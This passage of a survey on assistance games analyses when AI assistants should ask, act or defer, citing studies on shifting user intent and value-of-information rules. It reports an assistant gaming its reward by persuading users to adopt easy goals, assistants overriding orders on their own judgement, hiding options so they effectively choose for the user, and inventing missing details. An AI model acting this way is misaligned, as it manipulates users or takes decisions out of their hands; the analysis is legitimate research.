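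An open-universe game can represent such changes in the user's goals, but if the assistant can influence which goals the user adopts, it can raise its reward by encouraging ones that are easy to satisfy. For example, an assistant earns three extra points if it persuades a shopper to want candles, napkins and a cake stand and then supplies them. GOOD doesn't optimise this reward directly, but an assistant trained to do so would have a reason to upsell. CIRL avoids this problem by assuming that the user's goals don't change.

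*LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (Tack, Laban and Neville, 2026) distinguishes three things a user can do during a conversation: reveal a detail of a fixed intent ("I am vegan"), revise a detail (Manhattan to Brooklyn), or switch tasks (from finding a restaurant to booking it). An assistance game with a fixed θ can model the first, but it needs further assumptions to model the other two.

They turned ordinary test questions into conversations with two of each kind of change. Every conversation ended with the original question as the user's current request, so the original answer still applied. GPT 5.5 fell from 99% to 80.5% on school mathematics, from 80% to 71% on database queries, from 65% to 57% on web research, and from 86% to 80% on software repairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 2 points on software repairs but 16 on mathematics. These scores don't separate the drop caused by changed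 goals from the drop caused by longer conversations.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested that distinction with 414 tasks in mathematics, code, databases and the use of software tools. In one, a user works out the cost of four bags and then suggests buying two instead. The user either accepts the change, which halves the answer from $300 to $150, or rejects it, which leaves the answer at $300. Averages for eight models were:

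| How the user gave the task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| In one message | 91.7% |
| Spread over several messages | 55.4% |
| Spread out, with two clarifications | 51.0% |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and accepted | 49.9% |
| Spread out, with a change proposed and rejected | 47.4% |

Spreading out the information caused most of the loss in accuracy, even though the user's intent stayed the same. An accepted change lowered accuracy by only about one point more than a clarification that changed nothing. A rejected change lowered accuracy more than an accepted one, although after a rejection the model only had to carry on as before. Of the new wrong answers after a rejection, 60% contained the rejected proposal. In the four models that Chen and colleagues examined most closely, four rejected proposals in a row lowered accuracy by 21 points, compared with 8 points for four rounds of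 clarification. The models seemed to treat anything the user mentioned as something the user wanted.

Some models' scores fell less. Claude Sonnet 5 averaged 62% across the four kinds of task both with no change and with an accepted change, and 59% after a rejected change. None of the models in either study is among the strongest of late 2026, and the users followed scripts, so the exact losses may not apply to current assistants.

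Chen and colleagues also trained four smaller models to handle these conversations. Each model read the whole conversation and learned to match the predictions of a frozen copy of itself, which received the currently valid task in one message. Average accuracy rose from 40% to 51%. When a proposed change had been rejected, accuracy rose from 31% to 39%, about as much as with ordinary training on worked examples.

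Given the 91.7% for single messages, an assistant would probably benefit from keeping a short, current statement of the user's goals, as GOOD does, and working from that instead of the full conversation. This would help only if the statement were correct, because an assistant that wrote down the rejected two bags would base its later actions on that mistake.

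## Deciding whether to ask, act or wait to be corrected

An assistant that is unsure what the user wants can ask a question, act on its best guess, or act and count on the user to correct a mistake. CLIPS never asks, and GOOD leaves the choice to a language model's judgement. Under a more exact rule from decision theory, the assistant estimates how much better it would do after hearing the answer (the value of information) and asks only if this gain outweighs the burden on the user.

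### What an answer is worth

Suppose a user asks an assistant to convert a price list to dollars. The assistant assigns a probability of 0.7 that the user means US dollars and 0.3 that the user means Canadian dollars. It scores 1 point for the right conversion and 0 for the wrong one.

An assistant that acts at once should choose US dollars, which gives an average reward of 0.7. If it asks first and the user always answers correctly, the reward is 1 − c, where c is the burden of the question on the user. The answer raises the expected reward by 0.3, so the question is worth asking if c is below 0.3.

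Now suppose the user misreads the question and names the wrong currency 10% of the time. The assistant can be 95% sure of US dollars after hearing "US" and 79% sure of Canadian dollars after hearing "Canadian". It should follow the answer in both cases, which earns 0.9 on average before costs, so the answer is worth 0.2. If the user were wrong 30% of the time, the assistant could do no better than choose US dollars whatever it heard, so the answer would be worth nothing.

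The user may also be able to correct a wrong conversion, in which case k is the reward lost through the trouble of complaining and any harm from the mistake. Acting first then earns 1 with probability 0.7 and 1 − k with probability 0.3, or 1 − 0.3k on average. If the assistant asks first, the user has to answer every time, but if it acts first, the user has to correct it only 30% of the time. Acting first is therefore better unless k is more than 3.3 times the reward lost by answering a question. A few words may be enough to correct a price list on the user's screen, but k is much larger if the assistant has already sent the list to a customer.

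| What happens | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| The assistant converts to US dollars and the matter ends there | 0.7 |
| It asks, and the answer is always right | 1 − c |
| It asks, and the answer is wrong 10% of the time | 0.9 − c |
| It converts, and the user corrects every mistake | 1 − 0.3k |
| It converts, and the user notices only half the mistakes | 0.85 − 0.15k |

For the general rule, let G(a, θ) be the reward for action a when the intent is θ. Acting on belief b earns

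$$V(b) = \max_a \sum_\theta b(\theta)\, G(a, \theta)$$

and the value of a question q is

$$\text{VoI}(q) = \sum_y P(y \mid q, b)\, V(b_y) - V(b)$$

where b<sub>y</sub> is the belief after answer y. This value is never negative for an assistant that updates its beliefs correctly, because the assistant could always ignore the answer. It is zero when the same action would be best after every possible answer. It also grows with the stakes: if the right conversion were worth 10 points, a perfect answer would be worth 3.

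### Why reducing uncertainty is not enough

Many assistants follow a simpler rule and ask the question they expect to reduce their uncertainty most. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, −Σ b(θ) log₂ b(θ), which is zero when the assistant is certain and one bit when its belief is split evenly between two intents. A question's expected information gain is the average fall in entropy after its answer.

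Suppose the assistant also doesn't know whether the user wants the price list for a report or for a slide. The two are equally likely, whichever currency the user means, and the conversion is the same for both. Asking "report or slide?" yields one bit of information, but the assistant would choose US dollars after either answer, so its expected reward stays at 0.7. Asking about the currency yields only 0.88 bits, because the assistant already thinks US dollars are more likely, but the answer raises the expected reward by 0.3. An assistant that maximises information gain would ask "report or slide?" first, even though the answer wouldn't change what it does.

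Another common rule is to keep asking until confidence passes a threshold. An assistant that must be 90% sure of the currency before acting will ask whenever it is less sure, whether the penalty for asking is 0.01 or 0.5, and whether a mistake would waste a second or lose a contract.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, compared these approaches using GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their assistant prompts the language model for its probabilities, for the likely answers to several closed questions, and for updated probabilities after each imagined answer. In one test, the assistant either guesses which of 100 animals the user has in mind, for 1 point, or diagnoses one of 15 diseases, for 10 points. With the same penalty per question in both tasks, it asked questions about the diagnosis for several more rounds than an assistant with a confidence threshold.

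Dong and colleagues then varied the cost. For each cost, they tried nine settings of the rival rules, whereas their own method needed no tuning. With Gemini, the scores were:

| Cost per question | Best rival rule | Its score | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Ask until 90% confident | 8.30 | 8.64 |
| 0.02 | Ask until 90% confident | 6.88 | 7.72 |
| 0.05 | Ask five questions | 3.65 | 5.01 |
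| 0.10 | Ask until 50% confident | 2.28 | 1.38 |
| 0.20 | Ask nothing | 0 | −0.96 |

The best rival changed with the cost, which shows the weakness of a fixed threshold. But the value-of-information assistant lost at the two highest costs, and in the last row it would have done better by asking nothing. If its estimates had been accurate, asking would not have hurt its average score, so it probably overestimated how much its questions would help. Dong and colleagues did find that the models' probabilities were less reliable for diseases than for animals.

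### How REVOIR decides

REVOIR, the algorithm of Nguyen-Hien and colleagues, applies the same principle to the conversational assistance game and includes corrections in the calculation. It needs no training, because a language model carries out each step when the assistant has to decide:

1. The model proposes up to five interpretations of the request. It scores each from 0 to 10 for how well it fits the conversation, and REVOIR scales the scores into weights that add up to 1.
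2. The model drafts an answer and grades the draft against each interpretation. The weighted average of the grades, minus any cost, is the reward for acting now, R<sub>act</sub>.
3. If the user can make corrections, the model plays a user with each interpretation in turn and writes the correction that this user would send. It then revises the weights and grades a new draft.
4. The model writes five possible questions. For each question it simulates one answer per interpretation, 25 in all, and works out what acting would earn after each.
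5. REVOIR asks the best question if asking has a higher value than acting. Otherwise it acts.

Let b′ be the belief after a correction or an answer, P<sub>cor</sub> the probability of a correction, and C a cost. The two values are then approximately

$$V_{\text{act}}(b) = R_{\text{act}}(b) + P_{\text{cor}}\,\mathbb{E}\big[R_{\text{act}}(b') - C_{\text{correction}}\big]$$

$$V_{\text{ask}}(b) = \mathbb{E}\big[V_{\text{act}}(b') - C_{\text{question}} - C_{\text{answer}}\big]$$

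For the price list, acting is worth 0.7 + 0.3(1 − k) = 1 − 0.3k and asking is worth 1 − c, as before. If the conversation ends after the assistant's first attempt, P<sub>cor</sub> is zero, so acting is worth 0.7.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues introduce "VoI" as the expected improvement from an answer, but their equations use it for the whole expected reward after the answer. A perfect answer about the currency would have a VoI of 1 in their equations, although the gain is only 0.3. Both uses lead to the same decision, because comparing 1 − c with 0.7 is equivalent to comparing 0.3 with c. But a reader who mistook their VoI for the gain would conclude that nearly every question is worth asking.

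A language model samples a few drafts instead of finding the best possible action, so even an informative answer from the user may not help. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues bound this loss. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 and each draft has an 80% chance of earning a reward within 0.05 of the best possible. The expected shortfall is then at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.24 with one draft and at most 0.06 with three. An assistant that writes only one draft can therefore be sure of benefiting from a question only if the answer raises the best achievable reward by more than 0.24.

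In the question-answering experiment below, REVOIR also approximates the probability of a correction as one minus the largest weight. This gives the right figure for the price list, 0.3, but it is too high when one answer suits several interpretations. If five interpretations have equal weight and the answer satisfies them all, nobody would correct it, yet the approximation gives a probability of 0.8. If corrections carry no penalty, REVOIR would then value acting at 1.8, although the most it can earn is 1. The model is instructed to merge interpretations that share an answer, which should make this error less common. The error still favours acting, and it may partly explain REVOIR's tendency to act when users can correct it.

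### Answering ambiguous questions

The first experiment uses CondAmbigQA, a set of 2,000 questions that each have several possible meanings. For example, "Who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*?" has different answers for the 1947 film and the 1994 remake. GPT-4o-mini plays the user. It is given the intended meaning and replies to the assistant's questions. It also grades the final answer from 0 to 1. In one version, the assistant's first answer is final, and in the other, the user can reject it and explain what they meant.

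Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with several alternatives. In ReAct, a standard method, the model writes a line of reasoning and then asks or answers. A second version takes a majority vote over 20 ReAct attempts. The entropy rule uses REVOIR's interpretations but keeps asking until their weights are concentrated enough. REIGN is REVOIR with information gain in place of reward.

REVOIR and REIGN treat a message as free up to a set number of words, and the cost then rises to 1 at twice that length. The small budget in the table is 100 words for the assistant and 50 for the user, and the large budget is four times that. These are the results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B:

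| Method | Score, first answer final | Questions | Score, user can correct | Questions | Corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers directly | 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| ReAct | 0.54 | 3.8 | 0.57 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| ReAct, vote of 20 | 0.56 | 5.6 | 0.55 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| Entropy rule | 0.52 | 3.9 | 0.54 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| REIGN, small budget | 0.53 | 2.0 | 0.56 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| REIGN, large budget | 0.54 | 9.1 | 0.56 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
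| REVOIR, small budget | 0.54 | 1.9 | 0.56 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| REVOIR, large budget | 0.55 | 5.6 | 0.56 | 2.6 | 1.3 |

A ReAct assistant that has seen the right answer scores only 0.62, so there is little room for improvement. REVOIR's advantage here is that it interrupts the user less. On the small budget, it did about as well as ReAct while asking half as many questions. The vote of 20 was more accurate when the first answer was final, but it used about seven times as much text as REVOIR on the small budget. REVOIR is better if the user would give up more than 0.008 points of correctness to avoid a question.

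REVOIR asked about half as many questions when the user could make corrections. Its total of questions and corrections fell from 5.6 to 3.9 on the large budget but rose slightly on the small one, from 1.9 to 2.2. The other methods did not replace questions with corrections in this way, and the entropy rule's total rose from 3.9 to 11.9. REIGN had the highest score with corrections, 0.58 on a middle budget, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections, while REVOIR needed 3.6 for its best score of 0.57.

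The larger Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-5.4-mini gave similar results. With GPT-5.4-mini and no corrections, REIGN and the entropy rule were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. ReAct asked very few questions and was less accurate.

Setting GPT-5.4-mini to reason for longer did not help ReAct decide when to ask. Above the "low" reasoning setting, ReAct asked for very few clarifications, and its answers did not consistently improve. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found a similar pattern in other reasoning models. They suggest that the models use the extra reasoning to compose an answer instead of checking whether they need more information.

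Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was an exception to REVOIR's success. With this model, reasoning for longer and answering directly beat every method that asked questions, because the answers covered several meanings at once. For the question about Santa, the model named the actors from five film and television versions. Covering several meanings can be sensible because a question may add little. If a price list with both currencies is worth 0.9 to either kind of user, a perfect answer to "which dollars?" adds only 0.1. But the grading did not penalise long answers, so the experiment overstates how well this approach works for someone who wants a short one.

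Nine people from the researchers' university also reviewed some of the conversations. They agreed with the simulated user on whether the final answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases, but they agreed with only 8 of its 18 rejections. Six of the 10 rejected answers that people accepted conflicted with what the user was supposed to mean. Real users may therefore miss mistakes that the simulated user would catch, so relying on corrections may be riskier than the experiment suggests.

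### Cooking for someone with hidden preferences

The second experiment uses ADAPT, a text-based simulated household with more than 230 objects. The assistant must prepare something such as an omelette for a user with unstated preferences, for example "use non-dairy milk" or "serve beverages first". The score is the share of these preferences that the result satisfies. Every method used Llama-3.1-70B. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues took the other methods' results from the original ADAPT paper.

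| Method | Familiar users | New users | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 27.5% | 28.6% | 0 |
| ReAct | 36.1% | 36.8% | 2 |
| Fine-tuned to ask questions | 44.1% | 42.9% | 10 |
| Always asks | 52.1% | 50.8% | 22 |
| REVOIR | 51.5% | 49.5% | 2 |
| REVOIR with example users | 58.8% | 56.0% | 2 |
| Knows the preferences | 65.5% | 65.5% | 0 |

REVOIR satisfied 56% of a new user's preferences when its instructions included examples of other users' preferences. The fine-tuned assistant satisfied 43% and asked about five times as many questions. The 58.8% figure for familiar users is less meaningful because the examples included the tested user's own profile.

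Much of REVOIR's advantage came from how it represented preferences. The version in the table keeps a separate probability for each preference. Another version keeps six complete lists of preferences and weights them the way it weights interpretations of a question. Without examples, that version scored between 33% and 36%, no better than ReAct, although it used the same rule for deciding when to ask. Six lists cover few of the 1,024 combinations that ten independent yes-or-no preferences allow. With examples, the second version reached about 50%. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues did not test REIGN or an entropy rule in the household, so this experiment can't separate the effect of the value-of-information rule from the effects of REVOIR's other parts.

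### Looking ahead

Both REVOIR and the method of Dong and colleagues look only one question ahead, so they can stop asking too early. Suppose a user has one of 100 equally likely animals in mind, and the assistant earns 1 point for a correct guess and loses 0.05 for each question. Any useful yes-or-no question raises the chance of a correct guess from 1/100 to 2/100. A one-step rule values that answer at 0.01, which is less than 0.05, so the assistant guesses at once. But seven questions that each halve the possibilities would identify the animal and earn 1 − 0.35 = 0.65. The one-step rule also scores "Is it a mammal?" and "Is it a zebra?" equally, since both raise the chance by the same amount. Information gain favours the question that splits the animals more evenly, and can be the better guide when the assistant needs several answers before any of them changes what it does.

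In a long task, the assistant also has to consider when to ask. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues had REVOIR ask all its questions before it began cooking, because its one-step estimate is hard to apply when questions and actions alternate. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured what an assistant loses by waiting. They removed a piece of information from each task and supplied it after the assistant had completed a certain share of the work. Scores are the chance that at least one of three attempts succeeded:

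| When the information arrived | Goal missing, tool use | Data source missing, tool use | Goal missing, code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 |
| After 10% of the work | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 |
| After 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| After 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
| After 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 |
| After 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

In the tool-use tasks, learning the goal early almost doubled the success rate, but learning it after 70% of the work made no difference. Gulati and colleagues explain this with an upper limit on the value of an answer. If a fraction C of the work so far depends on the missing information and the assistant can't undo that work, the answer keeps at most 1 − C of its original value. An answer about the currency that was worth 0.3 at the start would be worth at most 0.18 once the assistant had irreversibly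 based 40% of its work on US dollars.

In Gulati and colleagues' code-repair results, even an assistant that learned the goal after 90% of the work succeeded far more often than one that never learned it. This contradicts their conclusion that clarification after the midpoint of the work is worse than none. Each column combines only 18 to 28 task-model pairs, so the exact shape of the decline is uncertain.

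The same reasoning applies to corrections. The cost k is small if the user sees one converted price and objects, and large if the assistant has already built a quarterly forecast on the wrong currency. An assistant that relies on being corrected therefore has good reason to show the user some of its work early.

### How often assistants ask in practice

Without a method such as REVOIR, many models ask too few questions. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarises earlier tests in which ten language models asked for clarification too rarely, and this got worse as the conversation went on. In another test, assistants that used software tools tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

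Models also differ in how often they ask. Gulati and colleagues ran three models for 100 sessions each on seven office tasks, with information missing and a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average 43% and 50% of the way through, too late to help much in the tool-use tasks when the goal was missing. GPT-5.2 asked more often than Claude but succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude.

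Results for newer models are scarce. *AM-Bench* (2026) includes some runs of GPT-Sol and GLM-5.3 on tasks with the goal or other details removed. In one, GPT-Sol asked which company's transactions it should identify and where to save the result. These runs show that newer models can notice an obvious gap in a task, but not how often they ask or whether they weigh the benefit of an answer against the user's trouble in giving it.

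Assistants may ask badly partly because a single confidence score mixes two kinds of doubt. An assistant looking for a shirt may be unsure because the shop has hundreds of similar shirts or because the user never mentioned a size, and the user can help only with the size. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the model report two numbers at each step: how confident it is in its next action, and how incomplete the request is on a scale from 0 to 1. The assistant asks if the second number is 0.5 or more.

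Matsnev tested separating the two kinds of doubt on five models in a simulated shop and a simulated household, after removing details from half the requests. The results were measured by F1, which combines the share of the assistant's questions that were necessary with the share of incomplete requests it noticed. In the household, the average F1 was 0.68, 73% higher than with a single confidence score. But an assistant that asked about every request would score 0.67, because half of the requests were incomplete. In the shop, the average was 0.46. Separating the two kinds of doubt was clearly better than using a single confidence score, but the models were still poor at recognising incomplete requests.

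The method also still needs a threshold, and the right one depends on the model. Raising it from 0.25 to 0.75 in the household setting cut the share of incomplete requests that GPT-5.1 detected from 62% to 4%, whereas DeepSeek-v3.2 performed best at 0.75. An incomplete request also isn't always worth asking about. A user who says "Put a mug somewhere" may not care where it goes. Reporting the extra number also slightly lowered average task success, to 27.0% from 28.6% with the simplest method.

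*Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (Dai, He and colleagues, 2026) measures whether assistants narrow down the task before they commit to it. A simulated user starts with a vague request such as "I need something to keep him busy", when the real goal is a particular toy excavator. After each turn, the researchers ask the assistant to rank 15 possible tasks, one of which is correct. They do this in a separate conversation so that they can track the assistant's belief without giving it hints.

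Across 14 models, with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting, the right task ranked first when the assistant committed in 22% of shopping tasks, 28% of professional tasks and 32% of command-line tasks. Random guessing would be right 7% of the time. GPT-5.4 committed within about two turns on all three kinds of task and learned almost nothing from the conversation. Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better on command-line tasks, at 61%. Longer conversations did not guarantee success. The small Qwen3.5-9B took six to nine turns but found the right product only 16% of the time.

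These figures exaggerate the harm to the user, because only an exact match counts as a success. A different toy excavator might have pleased the child just as much, and then there would have been no value in asking a question to tell the two apart.

Dai and colleagues also put people in the assistant's place for five products, with more specific opening requests. The 50 participants identified the right product 48% of the time, compared with about 25% for the median model and 37% for the best. With so few conversations, the gap between people and the best model could be due to chance. When the researchers gave the models the participants' conversations and asked them to identify the product, the median model's accuracy rose to 49.5%, so at least half of the models did about as well as people once someone else had asked the questions.

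## When the user's messages are mistaken or strategic

An assistant uses a model of the user to interpret messages and decide what to ask, but real users don't always behave as the model predicts. They may choose words carelessly, misunderstand what the assistant tells them, or mislead it on purpose. Carelessness and misunderstanding do harm even when the user and the assistant want the same thing, but deliberate deception becomes a serious problem only when their interests diverge.

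### Careless speakers

Take the guest who asks for "tea" when plain tea and tea with milk are equally likely. An assistant that expects a careful speaker (β = 4) gives plain tea a probability of 0.94. But suppose guests really pick at random among the descriptions that are true. Those who want milk then say "tea" half the time, so the probability of plain tea should be only

$$\frac{1}{1 + \tfrac12} = \tfrac23$$

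If the assistant has to pour at once, this mistake does no harm, because plain tea is the better guess either way. It matters when the assistant can ask about milk first. Suppose the right drink earns 1 point and a question costs 0.1:

| After hearing "tea" | Pour plain tea | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| The guest is careless | 0.67 | 0.90 |
| The guest is careful | 0.94 | 0.90 |

An assistant that wrongly expects careful guests pours at once and loses 0.23 points on average, compared with 0.04 for one that wrongly expects careless guests and asks an unnecessary question.

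Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, looked for a general version of this asymmetry. They distinguish a literal user, who acts as if alone, from a teaching user, who chooses actions that will inform the assistant. A literal assistant is the best response to a literal user, and a pragmatic assistant is the best response to a teaching user. Writing U(user, assistant) for the reward that a pair earns, they prove that in any game with a shared reward

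$$U(\text{teaching}, \text{pragmatic}) \ge U(\text{teaching}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{literal}) \ge U(\text{literal}, \text{pragmatic})$$

The proof has one step for each inequality. No assistant does better with a teaching user than the pragmatic one, because it is the best response to that user. A user who teaches a literal assistant does at least as well as one who acts without regard to it, because otherwise the user would not teach. No assistant does better with a literal user than the literal one. So a literal assistant with a teaching user does at least as well as a pragmatic assistant that treats a literal user's behaviour as teaching.

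A designer can't choose an assistant from this result alone, because the two mismatched pairs contain different users. Suppose the four rewards are 10, 5, 4 and 3. The pragmatic assistant then earns 5 points more than the literal assistant with every teaching user and 1 point less with every literal user, so it is the better choice unless more than five-sixths of users are literal. Other rewards that are consistent with the theorem would favour the literal assistant.

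Milli and Dragan's results with real people give a stronger reason for caution. They reused an earlier experiment in which 60 participants crossed a grid towards a goal worth 10 points. The grid had tiles in three colours, and each colour was either safe or lost the participant 2 points per tile. Some participants earned points only for their own moves. Others knew that a learner would study their path and that they would also receive the learner's points. The literal assistant was better than the pragmatic one at using the first group's paths to infer which colours were safe. It was also slightly, but not significantly, better with the second group, who were trying to teach. The pragmatic assistant had done better with simulated teachers.

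Part of the explanation is that the teaching model fitted only 70% of the people trying to teach better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mix of people, the pragmatic assistant's accuracy fell by ten percentage points to 90%, while the literal assistant's hardly changed. But even at 90%, the pragmatic assistant would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also have departed from the model in ways that nobody had identified.

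Pragmatic assistants have done better in experiments with words. In Sumers and colleagues' mushroom experiment, every pragmatic listener did better with people's messages than the literal listener did. People may have more practice choosing informative words than informative routes across coloured tiles. But the pragmatic listeners' advantage was modest, and participants chose from a fixed set of true and false statements, which leaves less room for careless wording than ordinary speech does.

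### Following mistaken orders

A user can also phrase an order clearly and still order the wrong thing. Suppose a cooking assistant is 99% sure that its user is vegetarian when the user types "add the chicken". Vegetarians type this by mistake when they mean chickpeas in 2% of orders, and meat-eaters order chicken half the time. The assistant should still be 80% sure that the user is vegetarian, so if it simply obeys, it will probably add meat to a vegetarian's dinner.

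Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study this trade-off in a game where the user gives an order at every step and the assistant decides whether to follow it. The assistant treats each order as evidence about what the user wants. They prove that the best such assistant never does worse on average than one that always obeys, and that it always obeys only if the user never makes mistakes. The more mistakes the user makes, the more the assistant can eventually gain by using its own judgement, but the longer it takes to reach that gain, because each order reveals less.

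These guarantees assume that the assistant's model is right. Suppose the chicken is for a guest. An assistant whose model includes the user's diet but not guests will treat the order as a slip and confidently cook the wrong meal. Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of error by removing some of the ten features that determined the user's reward from the assistant's model. The assistant then disobeyed more than it should have, and sometimes did worse than if it had always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The assistant obeyed more often than necessary, but it still did better than if it had always obeyed, and it eventually gained as much as it would have with the correct model. A designer who is unsure what users care about should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

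Milli and colleagues also found a reason to avoid the theoretically best assistant. If it misjudges how error-prone the user is, it gives its prior the wrong weight, which can change its behaviour. A simpler assistant ignores its prior and adopts whatever preferences make the user's orders most probable. If it misjudges how error-prone a Boltzmann user is, it also misjudges how strong the user's preferences are, but it still ranks the actions in the same order, so its behaviour doesn't change.

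When the simpler assistant has seen only one order, it will follow that order as long as some set of preferences could justify it, which provides a test for missing features. The assistant obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether the preferences it would infer from that order alone would lead it to take the same action. If the actions often differ, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. In simulations, this test improved results when features were missing and did not worsen later results when none were.

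The assistant in this game can only obey or disobey, but in conversation it could also ask a question. In the chicken example, asking "Did you mean chickpeas?" would raise the chance of the right dinner from 80% to nearly 100%. The question is worth asking if the trouble of answering it is less than about a fifth of the right dinner's value to the user.

### Users who don't answer properly

Clarifying questions help less if the user isn't paying attention. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR with a simulated user who dismissed 20% of its questions with replies such as "Just go with your best guess." REVOIR's own user model did not include such replies. REVOIR still gave the most accurate answers with both sizes of Llama 3.1 tested when its first answer was final. When the user could make corrections, REVOIR with the smaller model came within 0.004 of the information-gain version while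 asking about half as many questions. In further tests with the smaller model, the researchers raised the share of dismissive replies as high as 90%. REVOIR and the information-gain version largely kept their accuracy, while the ReAct assistants became visibly less accurate.

Dismissive replies are a fairly mild test, because they waste a question without misleading the assistant. In the price-list example from the last section, an assistant that is 70% sure the user means US dollars values a perfect answer at 0.3. If the user dismisses the question 20% of the time, the answer is worth 0.24, so the assistant asks when it shouldn't only if the penalty for asking is between 0.24 and 0.3. If the user instead names the wrong currency 20% of the time, the answer is worth only 0.1. An assistant that trusts the answer completely will then ask many questions that aren't worth asking, and will be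 too confident after each answer.

### When the user misreads the assistant

The assistant's messages can go wrong too. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a user has to run a command with one of two flags (options that change what the command does). Each flag is equally likely to be the better one. The better flag is worth either 1 point or 7, with equal probability, and the other is worth nothing. The assistant can show the full manual page, which gives the exact values, or a short summary, which identifies only the better flag.

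A perfectly rational user would earn 4 points on average with either. A noisily rational user with β = 1 picks the better flag with a probability that depends on how much seems to be at stake:

| What the user reads | Apparent difference | Chance of picking the better flag | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |
| Full page, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Full page, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |

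The full page therefore yields (0.73 + 6.99)/2 = 3.86, slightly less than the summary. Neither player has private information in this example, so the assistant benefits from withholding detail only because the user makes mistakes.

The user does worse with the full page because it sometimes shows that little is at stake, and a Boltzmann user is careless when the options differ little in value. The summary hides this, so the user is moderately careful every time. Emmons and colleagues instead attribute the result to a long page being easier to misinterpret, but the calculation doesn't include the page's length.

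The advantage also depends on how reliable the user is:

| β | Summary | Full page |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.39 | 2.60 |
| 0.5 | 3.52 | 3.71 |
| 1 | 3.93 | 3.86 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 3.94 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The most erratic users do better with the full page. They make many mistakes whatever they read, so they benefit from knowing when 7 points are at stake. Emmons and colleagues prove that for every value of β there is some game in which the assistant has to withhold information, but the payoffs must differ for different users. An assistant that always simplifies for unreliable users would sometimes make their choices worse.

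In their simulated shopping game, if the user chooses almost at random (β = 0.01), an assistant with private information about only two of the five products does best to hide four of them. The assistant then in effect makes the choice itself, even though it knows less than the user. Hiding so many products does more harm as β rises and the user chooses less randomly.

An assistant that decides how much to tell people therefore needs a good estimate of how they handle detail, because a wrong estimate can leave them worse off. In the flag example, a summary gains 0.07 points for a user with β = 1 and loses 0.19 for one with β = 0.5. An assistant that underestimates a competent user may also take decisions away from them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could be open about what they leave out and let users override the choice. A summary with a link to the full page shows users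 that something was left out and lets them read it.

### Why honesty pays when the reward is shared

None of these users has a reason to lie. Let a*(θ) be the action that earns the most when the intent is θ, and suppose the assistant believes what the user tells it. For every false report θ′,

$$R(a^*(\theta); \theta) \ge R(a^*(\theta'); \theta)$$

The user has no incentive to lie, because a lie can only lead the assistant to an action that suits preferences the user doesn't have. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* reaches the same conclusion for several variants of the assistance game.

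This argument assumes the assistant acts on the message as stated. Suppose a heating assistant has learned that users make mistakes, so it sets the temperature halfway between the request and its usual 20 degrees. A user who wants 24 degrees should then ask for 28. The exaggeration helps both players, and an assistant that knows about it can work out the temperature the user wants. But if the assistant starts to take requests literally while the user keeps exaggerating, the room will be 4 degrees too warm.

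An honest but noisy user can also send false messages by mistake. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty* concludes that an assistant will remain under such a user's supervision only if it keeps track of its uncertainty about what the user wants.

### How much a biased user can say

Honesty is harder to sustain if the assistant also serves someone else. Suppose an office heating assistant follows the company's energy rules, which set the temperature between 18 and 28 degrees depending on how cold the user feels. Only the user knows how cold they feel, and they always want the room half a degree warmer than the rules allow.

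If the assistant believed exact requests, the user would add half a degree. The assistant could allow for this by subtracting half a degree, but then the user would add a full degree, and so on. No precise way of speaking is stable, but vaguer requests can be stable because exaggerating would mean jumping to a much warmer category and overshooting.

The economists Crawford and Sobel worked out how vague the messages have to be in 1982, in a result that *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* restates. Put the right temperature on a scale from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and let b be the gap between what the user wants and what the assistant will do. Each player's loss is the square of the distance from their ideal. In every equilibrium, the user's messages divide the scale into a limited number of intervals, and the assistant learns only which interval the truth lies in.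 The number of intervals N must satisfy

$$2bN(N-1) < 1$$

The bound comes from the user's temptation to exaggerate. A user on the border between two intervals must find both messages equally good. Since the user wants more heat than the assistant will give, each interval must be 4b wider than the one below it. If the narrowest has width w, then N intervals have a total width of Nw + 2bN(N − 1). This total must equal 1 and w must be positive, so 2bN(N − 1) must be less than 1.

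| Gap in the office | b | Distinguishable messages |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 degrees | 0.25 | 1 |
| 1 degree | 0.10 | 2 |
| 0.5 degrees | 0.05 | 3 |
| 0.1 degrees | 0.01 | 7 |

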